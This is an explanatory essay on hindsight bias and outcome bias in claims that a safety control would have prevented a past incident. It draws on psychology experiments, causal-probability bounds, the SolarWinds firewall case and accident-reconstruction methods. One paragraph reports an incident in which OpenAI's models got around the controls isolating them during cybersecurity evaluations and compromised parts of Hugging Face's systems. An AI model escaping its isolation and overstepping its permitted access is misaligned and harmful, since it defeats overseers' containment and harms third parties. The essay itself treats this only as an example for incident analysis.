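# Hindsight bias in claims that a safety control would have prevented past incidents

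## What it means to claim that a control would have prevented an incident

After a security breach, an industrial accident or a failure of an AI system, people usually look for the measure that would have prevented it. They tend to overstate what that measure would have achieved, partly because of the psychology of judging past events and partly because of how they pick the incidents and design the measure.

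In an invented case, a thief buys an employee's password on a criminal forum, logs in to a company's network at night from an unfamiliar laptop and copies the customer database. A week later, a reviewer reads the logs and writes that a login check "would have stopped" the theft. The check would have sent a code to the employee's phone whenever a new device signed in.

The login check is a *control*, which is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a filter, a monitor, an isolation rule or a human check. The reviewer's sentence is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. More specifically, it is a *prevention claim*, a claim that a given control would have prevented a known incident. Nobody can observe whether it is true, because the breach happened only once, without the check in place.

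A claim that a control would have prevented an incident is usually reused outside the incident review. Suppose a company's reviewer concludes that a new check would have stopped last year's breach, and the company installs it. A hospital then asks whether it can trust the company with patient records. The company replies with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes the reviewer's conclusion as evidence. That conclusion supports the company's case for future safety only if the reviewer judged the breach correctly and future attacks resemble it.

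### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, gives the example of a malpractice suit. After seeing an unmistakable tumour on a recent X-ray, a doctor testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier X-ray, which looks clean to the unaided eye.

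*Outcome bias* is the separate error of judging a decision's quality by how it turned out. Six months before the breach, the company's managers may have postponed the login check because it kept locking out travelling sales staff. A reviewer who says the managers should have seen the breach coming may be showing hindsight bias, while one who accepts that the risk looked small at the time but still marks the decision down because a breach followed is showing outcome bias.

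*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) tested whether outcomes change how people rate a decision when they know the risk. The 692 online participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8 percent of the people who have it. They had to state that percentage correctly before continuing, so a changed estimate of the risk is unlikely to explain the difference in their ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision to operate received an average rating of 1.81 from participants told that the operation succeeded and 0.45 from those told that it failed. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count in such ratings showed the effect.

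Hindsight bias threatens a prevention claim more directly than outcome bias does, because the claim is about what a control would have done and leaves open who deserves blame. Outcome bias affects the claim indirectly when a reviewer decides that leaving out the control was a blunder and then treats that judgment as proof that the control would have worked.

### What the experiments measured

Research on hindsight bias starts from three experiments with students in Israel, which Fischhoff described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In Experiment 1, each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage, on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, came with four possible endings: British victory, Gurkha victory, and stalemate with or without a peace settlement. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups read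 the same passage plus a final sentence presenting one of the endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups received a false report. All the students then divided 100 percent among the endings according to how likely each had been, given the passage.

In one run of the experiment, the Before group gave British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Students who believed a false report that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent in the Before group. Fischhoff also used three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, and ran two of the four events twice, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had been told an ending rated it more probable than the Before group did. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage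 points and averaged 10.8, which roughly doubled the odds. The proportional increase was largest for unlikely endings, partly because the Before odds are the denominator of the ratio.

The reports also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the passage's remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. Similarly, when a reviewer goes through login records after a breach, the night-time login from a new laptop stands out among thousands of entries because the reviewer knows it led to the breach.

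Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly reduced the bias. In Experiment 2, students had to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In Experiment 3, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the average shift was 8.7 points. Neither figure differs reliably from the original 10.8. Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

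Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that much of the shift in judgement that comes with hindsight can be rational. People involved at the time usually have evidence that a later judge never sees, and evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. Learning that a train derailed is therefore some reason to think that the railway's staff had evidence of danger. Even a judge who has all the evidence may be unsure how strongly it pointed to a derailment, and learning that the train derailed is some evidence about that too. Hedden concedes that people can shift their judgement too far.

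Fischhoff's data cannot settle how often they do. As he noted, there is no agreed way to assign the correct probability to a unique event, and a student who sensibly trusted a false report would also have shifted their estimate. But Hedden's defence does little to support a prevention claim. The breach is some evidence that password theft was a real danger that the company had reason to see. It provides almost no evidence about whether the login check would have worked, because nobody ran it.

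Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a modest average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher probability, which they called small. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0 and at most 27 percent of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of .39 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval .36 to .42). The two results are close, since a correlation of .17 corresponds to a difference of about .35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size. With a difference of .39, about 65 in 100 people who know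 the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not.

Guilbault and colleagues also found that hindsight bias was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and that it was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an average effect of .60 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Experiment 2 with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of .12. The other failure, from 2024, has the same extension on depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost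 the same words, so the two may not be independent. The wider literature is too large for these failures to overturn, but they make it unwise to treat Fischhoff's 10.8 points as a constant and subtract it from a reviewer's estimate.

### From "I knew it" to "this would have stopped it"

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three forms. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). For example, a company's security chief might recall warning about passwords when the meeting minutes show only a passing remark. *Inevitability* is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"). *Foreseeability* is a belief about one's own ability to predict events ("I knew it would happen").

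The forms of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. In a 2021 experiment reported in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points, while their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it had been fell by 12.6 and 8.5. A reviewer who sincerely says "nobody could have predicted this" may still misremember what people expected at the time.

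How foreseeable an incident seems also depends on who is judging. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel they were in control of a situation that went badly tend to say they could not have seen it coming, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew all along. If that pattern holds, the company's staff would understate how foreseeable the breach was, and outside commentators would overstate it.

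None of the three forms of hindsight bias is itself a belief about a control. Taken literally, inevitability even contradicts a prevention claim, because if the breach had to happen, no login check could have stopped it. Reviewers usually mean that it had to happen *given that the check was missing*. Roese and Vohs report that thinking about how things might have turned out differently can reduce hindsight bias, as long as people think only of the different outcome. The bias grows when they also fix on one prominent cause that explains the outcome in a satisfying way, as in "if she had trained harder, she would have won". A prevention claim has this form because it names a single missing cause, and the tidier the explanation, the less reason people feel to look for others. In the invented case, the thief also needed a database that any employee could copy and an alarm that nobody read at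 night.

Participants in these experiments judged how likely an event had been, not how likely a precaution was to work. Experiments on judging precautions are closer to the reviewer's task and belong in the discussion of what people knew at the time.

### Four sources of inflation

A prevention claim is inflated when it gives the control a better chance of stopping the incident, or later ones like it, than the control really had. That can happen in four ways:

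- The judge knows the outcome, and so takes the route to harm as more obvious than it was.
- The incidents are a selection, and those that suit the control are likelier to be in it.
- The designers fitted the control to the same incidents on which they now judge it.
- The claim holds the attacker fixed, as though a thief who ran into the control would have made no other attempt.

Of the problems with these claims, only the judge's knowledge of the outcome produces a psychological bias. The others would remain if a short program replaced the judge. Suppose a company finds twenty past breaches by searching its industry's reports for password theft, then reads them and writes a rule to catch the kind of logins they describe. A program runs the rule over the records and correctly reports that it catches all twenty. The company still has little idea how the rule would do against a breach it had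 not read about, or against a thief who, when asked for a code, calls the help desk and pretends to have lost the phone.

So a reviewer without hindsight bias can still badly overstate what a control would have prevented. Training reviewers to resist hindsight bias addresses only one of the four sources of error, and it may not be the largest, because the average psychological effect is modest.

### Why people make these claims anyway

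Serious incidents are rare, but they are useful evidence because they show what an attacker did in a working system, often by a route that testers had not considered and so had not tested. They are even rarer for advanced AI systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asking which controls would have stopped that incident invites bias, but refusing to ask would discard some of the best evidence available.

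Aviation is the standard example of how asking what would have prevented an accident can improve safety. In *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, Fiebig (2019) describes how two airliners collided over Brooklyn in 1960 in conditions that mirrored an accident four years earlier. This time the US aviation regulator investigated in public and turned the actions that would have prevented the collision into binding rules. Fiebig credits this method with the steady gains in safety that followed. However, the history has no comparison group, and aircraft and radar improved over the same decades. It also concerns accidents, whereas attackers can study new rules and look for ways around them.

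Fiebig, too, remarks that in hindsight everything can be considered preventable, and so calls an incident preventable only if established good practice would have stopped it or made it much smaller. The theft of more than 143 million people's records from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 qualifies, because a patch for the flaw already existed. A 2011 intrusion at the security company RSA does not qualify, because the attackers used a flaw for which no fix existed. That attack would have failed if one clerk had left an attachment unopened, but reading mail from outside was the clerk's job. The test rules out remedies that somebody thought of only afterwards, but it does not show whether the practice would have worked in a particular company. At Equifax, by the company's own account, an employee forgot to install the patch.

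Some engineers would rather avoid counterfactual claims about incidents altogether. *The problem with counterfactuals*, a post on a blog about software failures, argues that such reasoning comforts people without teaching them anything. Saying that a team should have heeded its email alerts doesn't explain why it ignored them, which may be because nine in ten called for no action. This is a fair complaint about reviews that stop at "they should have", but it has less force when somebody is deciding whether to install a control, because that decision needs some estimate of what the control would do. Roese and Vohs argue that knowledge gained in hindsight is useful for present and future choices but misleads when people use it to judge those who did not have it. A prevention claim in a safety case uses hindsight in both ways, because it judges a past incident in order to justify a future choice.

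## Stating the claim as a chain of conditions

"The login check would have stopped the theft" is too vague to test. The reviewer has to specify which version of the check the company would have used, which accounts it would have covered, at which step it would have interrupted the thief, and what counts as prevention. A better claim is "If the company had demanded a phone code for every login from a new device, on all staff accounts, the thief's first login would have failed, and nobody would have stolen the customer database in the following 30 days." Nobody can rerun the theft, but engineers can still find out whether the system would have recognised the laptop as new, and administrators can look up which accounts the check would have covered.

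Historians face the same problem. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, discusses the claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in June 1914. Austria-Hungary's response might have depended on whether the assassin never fired, fired and missed, or killed only the archduke's wife. "No war" could mean no Austro-Serbian war or no world war, either that summer or for several years. Levy also warns against too much detail, because each added detail makes the imagined situation less likely.

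The word "prevented" needs the most care because a control can stop an incident, delay it or make it smaller. Fiebig gives the example of Maersk, a shipping company that lost $200 million to $300 million in revenue to the NotPetya malware. The malware most likely entered through the automatic updates of a Ukrainian tax program, then spread from the Kyiv office through the whole company. Fiebig thinks the initial infection was nearly impossible to stop, but argues that dividing the network by country would have confined the damage to Maersk Ukraine. The claim that a divided network would have prevented the incident is therefore plausible if "prevented" means "made much smaller", but wrong if it means "stopped". A delay helps only if the defenders would have used the time, so a reviewer who claims that a control would have delayed an incident should say for how long and what the defenders would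 have done in that time.

### The four conditions

A control prevents an incident by interrupting it only if four conditions hold:

- R: the control was running where the attacker acted.
- D: it flagged or blocked the activity.
- A: someone acted in time, and the stop held.
- N: no other route led to the same harm.

The probability that the control would have prevented the incident is the product of four probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

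P(R) × P(D|R) × P(A|R,D) × P(N|R,D,A)

Suppose the company had chosen a milder version of the login check, which lets every login go ahead but alerts the security staff when the device is new. The reviewer estimates a 0.9 probability that the alert would have been running on the stolen account, 0.95 that it would then have flagged the laptop, 0.6 that the staff would then have locked the account before the thief finished copying, and 0.5 that the thief would then have had no other way to the database. The probability that the alert would have prevented the theft is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.26. A reviewer who tested only whether the alert recognises new laptops would report 0.95.

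The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If the thief has an even chance of finding another route, a perfect alert with a perfect response would prevent the theft at most half the time. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent adds little more than one percentage point to the overall probability of prevention.

Each factor has to be the probability for the incident in question, given that the earlier conditions held. The staff may act in time on 60 percent of all alerts but on only 20 percent of those that arrive at night. The thief came at night, so the right figure for A is 0.2, and the total falls to about 9 percent.

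If the check demands a phone code, it blocks the login automatically, so A depends on whether the block holds rather than on whether anyone reads an alert. The block might fail if the thief had also stolen the phone. If the block raises A from 0.6 to 0.95, the total rises from 26 to 41 percent. But a block interrupts honest users and a silent alert doesn't, so managers are more likely to grant exemptions. If exempting the travelling sales staff, whom the check kept locking out, lowered R to 0.6, the total would drop back to 27 percent. N may fall too, because a block shows the thief at once that the login has failed, which leaves more time to try something else.

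Reviewers will rarely know these probabilities to two decimal places, so ranges better reflect what they know. If R lies between 0.8 and 0.95, D between 0.9 and 0.98, A between 0.4 and 0.8 and N between 0.2 and 0.8, the total lies between 6 and 60 percent. The total reaches either extreme only if all four probabilities are at the same end of their ranges, so the true value is probably nearer the middle. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human response (A) and the other routes (N), so more tests of the detector would hardly reduce it.

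Multiplying probabilities can also make a claim look less likely than it is. Levy notes that a detailed outcome at the end of a long causal chain is improbable, because its probability is the product of those of the steps. A hostile reviewer could split any claim into many steps and give each a probability slightly below one. Ten steps at 0.9 each come to only 35 percent. Using four conditions limits the problem, provided that the reviewer estimates each one assuming the earlier ones held.

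The chain also leaves out some ways a control can help. A thief who knew about the check might have chosen another company. Repeated logins also give the alert more chances to work. If the thief had logged in on five nights and the alert had an independent 50 percent chance of flagging each login, the probability of at least one flag would have been 97 percent. D should therefore cover the whole incident, not just one login, and A would then depend on how early the flag came.

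### What data on many incidents can show

Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, formally defines the quantity that a prevention claim is about. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an event would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both happened. In a prevention claim, the cause is the absence of the control, so the probability of necessity is the chance that an incident at a place without the control would not have occurred with it. Pearl points out that this probability depends on whether other processes could still have produced the effect, which is condition N in the chain.

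Nobody can observe the same company both with and without the control, so even a perfect experiment on many companies usually leaves the probability of necessity uncertain. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives upper and lower limits for it.

Suppose researchers randomly assign a control to half of a very large number of companies. Over a year, 4 in 1,000 companies without the control have an incident, compared with 3 in 1,000 with it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects, so both rates describe the same mix of companies. That mix could contain up to four kinds of company, and the two rates do not determine how many there are of each. The table shows the two extreme possibilities.

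| What would happen to the company | Number per 1,000 if the control never causes an incident | Number per 1,000 if it causes as many as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Incident with or without the control | 3 | 0 |
| Incident only without the control | 1 | 4 |
| Incident only with the control | 0 | 3 |
| No incident either way | 996 | 993 |

Both columns fit the experiment's results exactly. In the column where the control never causes an incident, it would have averted one of the four incidents that happen without it, or 25 percent. In the other column, it would have averted all four but caused three new ones elsewhere. So the control would have averted between 25 and 100 percent of the incidents, and exactly 25 percent only if it never causes one.

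That assumption can be wrong, because controls can do harm. A login check that keeps locking people out may lead them to share an account that still works, and monitoring software with access to every machine gives attackers another program to break into.

The lower limit is one minus the ratio of the two rates, here 1 − 3/4. It exceeds 50 percent only when incidents are more than twice as common without the control as with it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk to decide whether an exposure "more probably than not" caused a harm. They call this a conservative reading of that standard because the true probability can be higher than the lower limit.

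Even if the figure is exactly 25 percent, it is an average. The control would have prevented one in four incidents, but the experiment does not show which ones. Population data like these therefore do not show whether the control would have prevented a particular company's incident.

But they can show that reviewers are overconfident on the whole. If the control never causes incidents, and reviewers in the experiment's uncontrolled group each claim a 95 percent chance that the control would have prevented the incident they reviewed, most of those claims must be wrong, because the average chance has to be 25 percent.

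People or companies that choose to go without a control may also differ from those in an experiment. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a patient, Mr. A, who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. From these figures alone, the probability that the drug caused his death appears to be only 12.5 percent. Outside the trial, where patients chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users.

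Combining the two sets of figures changes the answer. According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths. So none of the users would have died without the drug, which means it killed both users who died, and the probability that it killed Mr. A is 100 percent. This is because terminally ill patients had avoided the drug. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to make the point.

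Real data seldom give such a clear answer. Researchers can narrow the limits by calculating them separately for groups of similar cases, but a range usually remains. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which Kuroki and Cai did this for a related quantity, the share of all patients for whom the cause under study decides the outcome. Grouping the patients narrowed the range from 0–23.7 percent to 0–16.8 percent, which still includes zero.

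To judge a single incident, a reviewer needs a model of how it unfolded. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. He uses the evidence to update beliefs about the background conditions, changes the model only where the imagined difference requires it, and then works out what follows. In one of his examples, the pavement is slippery and a sprinkler is on, and he asks whether the pavement would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. The sprinkler in this model runs only in dry seasons, so its being on implies that it has not rained. Switching the sprinkler off in the model does not change that, so the pavement would not have been slippery.

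For the password theft, the login records are evidence about the thief's skill, patience and aims. The reviewer should keep those fixed, add the check and work out what the thief would have done next. Reviewers who just run the check over the recorded logins also keep the thief's actions fixed, including actions that made sense only because there was no check.

### Changing as little of history as possible

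Models of human conduct are much looser than models of sprinklers, and two people can imagine very different histories after the same change. Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), proposed six tests for such arguments in the study of history and politics:

1. State exactly what changes and what result should follow.
2. Link the change to the result with assumptions that are consistent with one another and with the change.
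3. Change as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. Use links that agree with well-established theory.
5. Use links that agree with well-established statistics.
6. Work out what those links imply about other, real cases, and check.

The last test is the easiest to run. If phone codes stop thieves who have bought passwords, companies that use the codes should suffer fewer thefts involving bought passwords than similar companies that do not.

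Changing as little of the past as possible matters most for a prevention claim, because every extra change is another possible reason for the better outcome. Levy advises finding out why people passed over an option. If they missed it because a message went astray, imagining that the message arrived is a small change. If they rejected it as too expensive, a historian who imagines them choosing it must also change their budget or priorities, and those changes would have had other effects.

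By this standard, imagining that the Equifax employee remembered to install the patch is a small change. Imagining the login check in place is a larger change, because the managers had postponed it over the problem of locked-out sales staff. The reviewer has to assume that the managers solved this problem, put up with it, or exempted the staff, and each assumption gives a different value for R.

Virmajoki, in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), does not fully accept the rule, arguing that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, although it is harder to judge because there may be no similar cases to compare. Virmajoki also warns against confusing what would have happened if something had been different with what would have happened in the most likely circumstances in which it was different. For example, if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen,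 Virmajoki would have eaten bread for breakfast. But the most likely reason for having no oatmeal is that nobody had been shopping, and then there would probably have been no bread either.

The same confusion affects claims about controls. An engineer who wants to know whether the login check works can assume it was switched on, which sets R to 1. A hospital deciding whether to trust the company with patient records needs to know what the company would have run, including any exemptions. A reviewer who gives the hospital the answer to the engineer's question has left out the first condition in the chain.

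Inconsistent assumptions are harder to spot. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible. In the password theft, the company already had an alarm that nobody read at night. A reviewer who assumes the staff would have answered the new alert within minutes has to explain why they would have treated it differently from the existing alarm.

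Levy adds that later events can return history to its old course. Many accounts of the Vietnam War treat a 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku as an important cause of US escalation. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. Levy says deliberate action can also return events to their old course, and an attacker who still wants the database has good reason to try again.

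Levy recommends comparing rival counterfactuals by the same standards to avoid favouring a convenient story. After an incident, a reviewer can do this by writing down the most plausible account in which the control was running and the harm happened anyway. If that account needs no more changes to history than the one in which the control succeeds, the reviewer has little reason to put the probability of prevention near 100 percent.

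### The SolarWinds firewall

Late in 2020, US officials learned of a large spying campaign that relied mainly on Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. The attackers had hidden malware in the copies of Orion that its maker, SolarWinds, sent to customers. Once installed, the malware contacted a server on the internet, which allowed the attackers to download more tools and move into the victim's network.

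Senator Ron Wyden asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) whether firewalls could have neutralised the malware by blocking outgoing connections from the servers that ran Orion. CISA (2021) agreed that this "would have neutralized the malware" if the firewall blocked every internet connection the servers tried to open. It had seen such firewalls block the connection attempts on some victims' networks, where the attackers got no further. CISA added that the measure does not work against all types of intrusion and may not be feasible for some agencies.

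CISA specifies the control and the step at which it would have acted. The firewall would have interrupted the malware after it reached the customer. It would not have stopped the attackers from tampering with SolarWinds' software, so it could not have prevented the whole attack.

The weakest condition in the chain may be R, that the firewall rule was in place. US standards and intelligence agencies had already published advice to block all traffic an organisation does not need, so the rule was not invented in hindsight. But CISA wrote that imposing specific settings on agencies broadly would be impractical because their needs differ. In SC Magazine's *Could better cyber hygiene have prevented the SolarWinds attack?*, Oliver Tavakoli of the security company Vectra said writing and maintaining a separate rule for each server would take a substantial investment.

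Tavakoli also said that Orion normally needs some connections to SolarWinds' support network, although SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that those connections added little. Tavakoli therefore described a milder rule that would allow only those connections and would still have stopped the malware's second stage. That rule would have left open a path to SolarWinds, which the attackers had already breached. CISA's statement covers only the stricter rule.

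Conditions D and A look much stronger. A firewall that blocks everything does not need to recognise malware, whereas EINSTEIN, the government's intrusion detection system, relied on known signs of attack. CISA wrote that no defender knew this malware's signs during the intrusions. The firewall also blocks connections without waiting for anyone to read an alert. The blocked attempts that CISA observed are direct evidence that the rule worked at this step.

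CISA's other observation, that the attackers got no further in those networks, is weaker evidence because almost every exposed network escaped further intrusion, with or without the firewall rule. Nearly 18,000 organisations were potentially exposed to the malicious software, and CISA estimated that the attackers went on to compromise far fewer. CyberScoop counted at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the campaign's victims. Even if the attackers had reached all of these victims through Orion, the victims would have been fewer than 1 in 100 of the exposed organisations. CISA also did not say how many networks with the rule it had seen.

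The remaining condition, N, is that the attackers had no other route. Tavakoli said they might have found another way into the same networks. CISA called the campaign only "largely associated" with SolarWinds, and CyberScoop reported that the attackers also used other software. A firewall in front of Orion would therefore not have protected victims they reached by other means. CISA's letter gives no count of those victims.

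The evidence supports the claim that, on a network running the infected Orion software, a firewall that blocked all of the Orion server's outgoing internet connections would very probably have stopped this malware from contacting the attackers. To estimate the probability that a particular agency would have escaped the campaign, a reviewer would still need to assess whether the agency could have blocked those connections and what these attackers would have done when the malware could not reach them.

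## Judging the incident from what was known at the time

A control can prevent an incident only if it is running when the attacker acts (condition R in the chain). Whether an organisation would have been running it depends partly on how worthwhile it looked beforehand, and people who know that an incident followed tend to overestimate how worthwhile it looked.

Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates and a story about a drawbridge. The city of Duluth has built the bridge over a river that freezes in winter, when no ships pass. Ice, debris or a loose boat could lodge under it and cause a flood. An operator on duty all winter could raise the bridge in time but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage. The students learned that the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above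 10 percent.

Each student listened to a half-hour recording with slides. In one version, a planning committee discussed whether to hire the operator. In the other, the city had hired nobody, a barge had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The same six witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in both. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never reached the height of the new bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years but could not say when. The students who heard the trial had to judge the chance of a flood from what the city knew when it decided.

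Six of the 25 students who heard the committee (24 percent) chose to hire the operator, while 15 of the 26 who heard the trial (57.7 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. With so few students, the gap of 34 percentage points is only a rough estimate, compatible with a true gap anywhere between about 8 and 59 points.

Part of the gap may have other causes. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial encourages people to assign blame in a way that a committee meeting does not, although the students who heard the trial also gave higher probabilities of a flood. Some students may have chosen a verdict first and then given a probability above or below 10 percent to match it. Students who favoured having the operator put the yearly chance of a flood at about 16 percent on average in the committee version and 18 percent in the trial version. The other students put it at about 7 percent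 on average in both.

The experiment also cannot show which group judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski mention a possible "foresight bias", a tendency to underrate whatever has not happened yet. A flood is also some evidence about how often floods happen. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, which averages 10. After a flood in the first winter, 15 percent is three times as likely as 5 percent, and the average rises to 12.5. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome should count as evidence of this kind. The higher figure is the right one for deciding whether to hire an operator next winter, but not for judging a city that had to decide before the flood.

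In the story, raising the bridge would certainly have prevented the flood. So the experiment shows that people who know the outcome overrate the need for a precaution compared with people who don't, but not that they overrate how well the precaution works. In a prevention claim, this error mainly inflates R, because a reviewer who thinks any sensible company would have had the login check will assume it was there.

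Knowing the outcome also draws attention away from the cost of the precaution. If the chance of a flood is 5 percent a year, the city has to pay an operator for 20 winters, on average, to prevent one flood, so it spends $2 million to save $1 million. The students who heard the trial were judging the one winter when the money would have been well spent. A reviewer of the password theft likewise looks at the one night when the login check would have been worth having, rather than the months when it would have locked out travelling sales staff.

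### When people learn how the other choice would have turned out

Aiyer and colleagues took the physician and the heart operation in their experiment from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the original experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on the scale from −3 to 3, and most decisions appeared twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. Students rated the version with the good outcome 0.70 points higher on average. They gave both versions the same rating in 46 percent of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

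Aiyer and colleagues removed that check by showing each participant only one ending. The gap for the physician's decision to operate was 1.36, compared with 0.90 in the original study. The participants and the setting also differed, so the design may not explain all of the increase. Like Aiyer's participants, though, incident reviewers see only one ending, the one in which the harm happened.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments more closely resembles a prevention claim. Forty students, who knew all the odds, rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. When he took the gamble, the students gave his decision an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, he found out what the gamble would have paid, and the students gave his decision an average of 15.1 if it would have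 paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Across all such cases, learning that the rejected option would have done better lowered the rating by about 5 points.

A reviewer who reads that "the login check would have stopped the theft" learns how the managers' decision to postpone the check turned out. Even if the claim is true, knowing this makes the decision look worse than it did on the evidence the managers had.

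### Rebuilding the view from inside

Accident investigators have developed a method for recovering what people knew at the time. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) describes how investigators go wrong and then explains the method.

Dekker's main example is an American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official report attributed the crew's errors to their hurry to land, citing remarks from more than half an hour of conversation. Dekker objects that the pilots had a specific reason for each remark when they made it. Once investigators have settled on "hurry" as the theme, they pick out the remarks that fit it, which makes the theme seem well supported.

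After the same crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were in a left turn. Dekker replies with a distinction from Woods, Johannesen, Cook and Sarter (1994) between data that were *available*, meaning physically present, and data that were *observable*, meaning the person could have noticed them given everything else they were doing and looking for. Investigators can easily confuse the two in hindsight because they already know which instrument mattered.

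The method has five steps. Investigators first set out the events in order, using the plain language of the people who do the work and avoiding psychological terms such as "loss of situation awareness". They then divide a long sequence into episodes. For each episode, they work out how the situation was changing and which data were present. Next, they identify each person's goals, knowledge and focus of attention to determine which data that person could have noticed. They wait until the last step to describe the events in general concepts that allow comparison with other accidents, and they link each concept to specific evidence so that others can check it.

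Suppose an investigator does this for the password theft. One engineer was on duty that night.

| Time | In the company's records | On the engineer's screens | What else needed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | A sales account logs in from a new laptop | Nothing, because login records go to a file | A payment server has just failed |
| 01:40 | An alarm about a large download reaches a shared mailbox | A count of unread messages that has been rising all week | Customers are reporting failed payments |
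| 02:05 | The download ends | A traffic graph that looks like the nightly backup | The payment server is restarting |

The investigator also learns that the mailbox had received 60 alarms that week, all caused by the backup, so ignoring the mailbox to repair the payment server was reasonable. Someone reading only the records would see a suspicious login, an alarm and half an hour to act.

The table also matters for the prevention claim, because an alert about the new laptop would have gone to the same mailbox as the other 60 messages. The engineer would probably not have read it before the download ended, which lowers the probability of a timely response (A). For an automated monitor, the timeline should list what data it received and when, which version was running, and how suspicious an event had to be to trigger an alarm.

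The investigator should rely on records made at the time wherever possible. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) in which participants repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, then tried to recreate those estimates after learning the outcome. They remembered the pattern well, but placed each rise in confidence earlier than it had happened. An engineer who says, weeks later, "by half past one I thought something was wrong" may be making the same mistake.

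How investigators present the timeline can affect hindsight bias too. Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment on a road accident in which a computer animation more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram. A polished animation of an intrusion could well have the same effect on a board of directors.

### The objection that a counterfactual describes an imagined system

Dekker criticizes counterfactuals themselves as well as careless timelines. According to one accident report, an airliner could have escaped a violent change of wind if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a particular engine thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. Dekker calls such conditions "often utopian" and says they explain nothing about why the crew did what they did. Counterfactuals also make the past look like a series of wrong choices, though the crew may not have experienced any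 of those moments as a choice.

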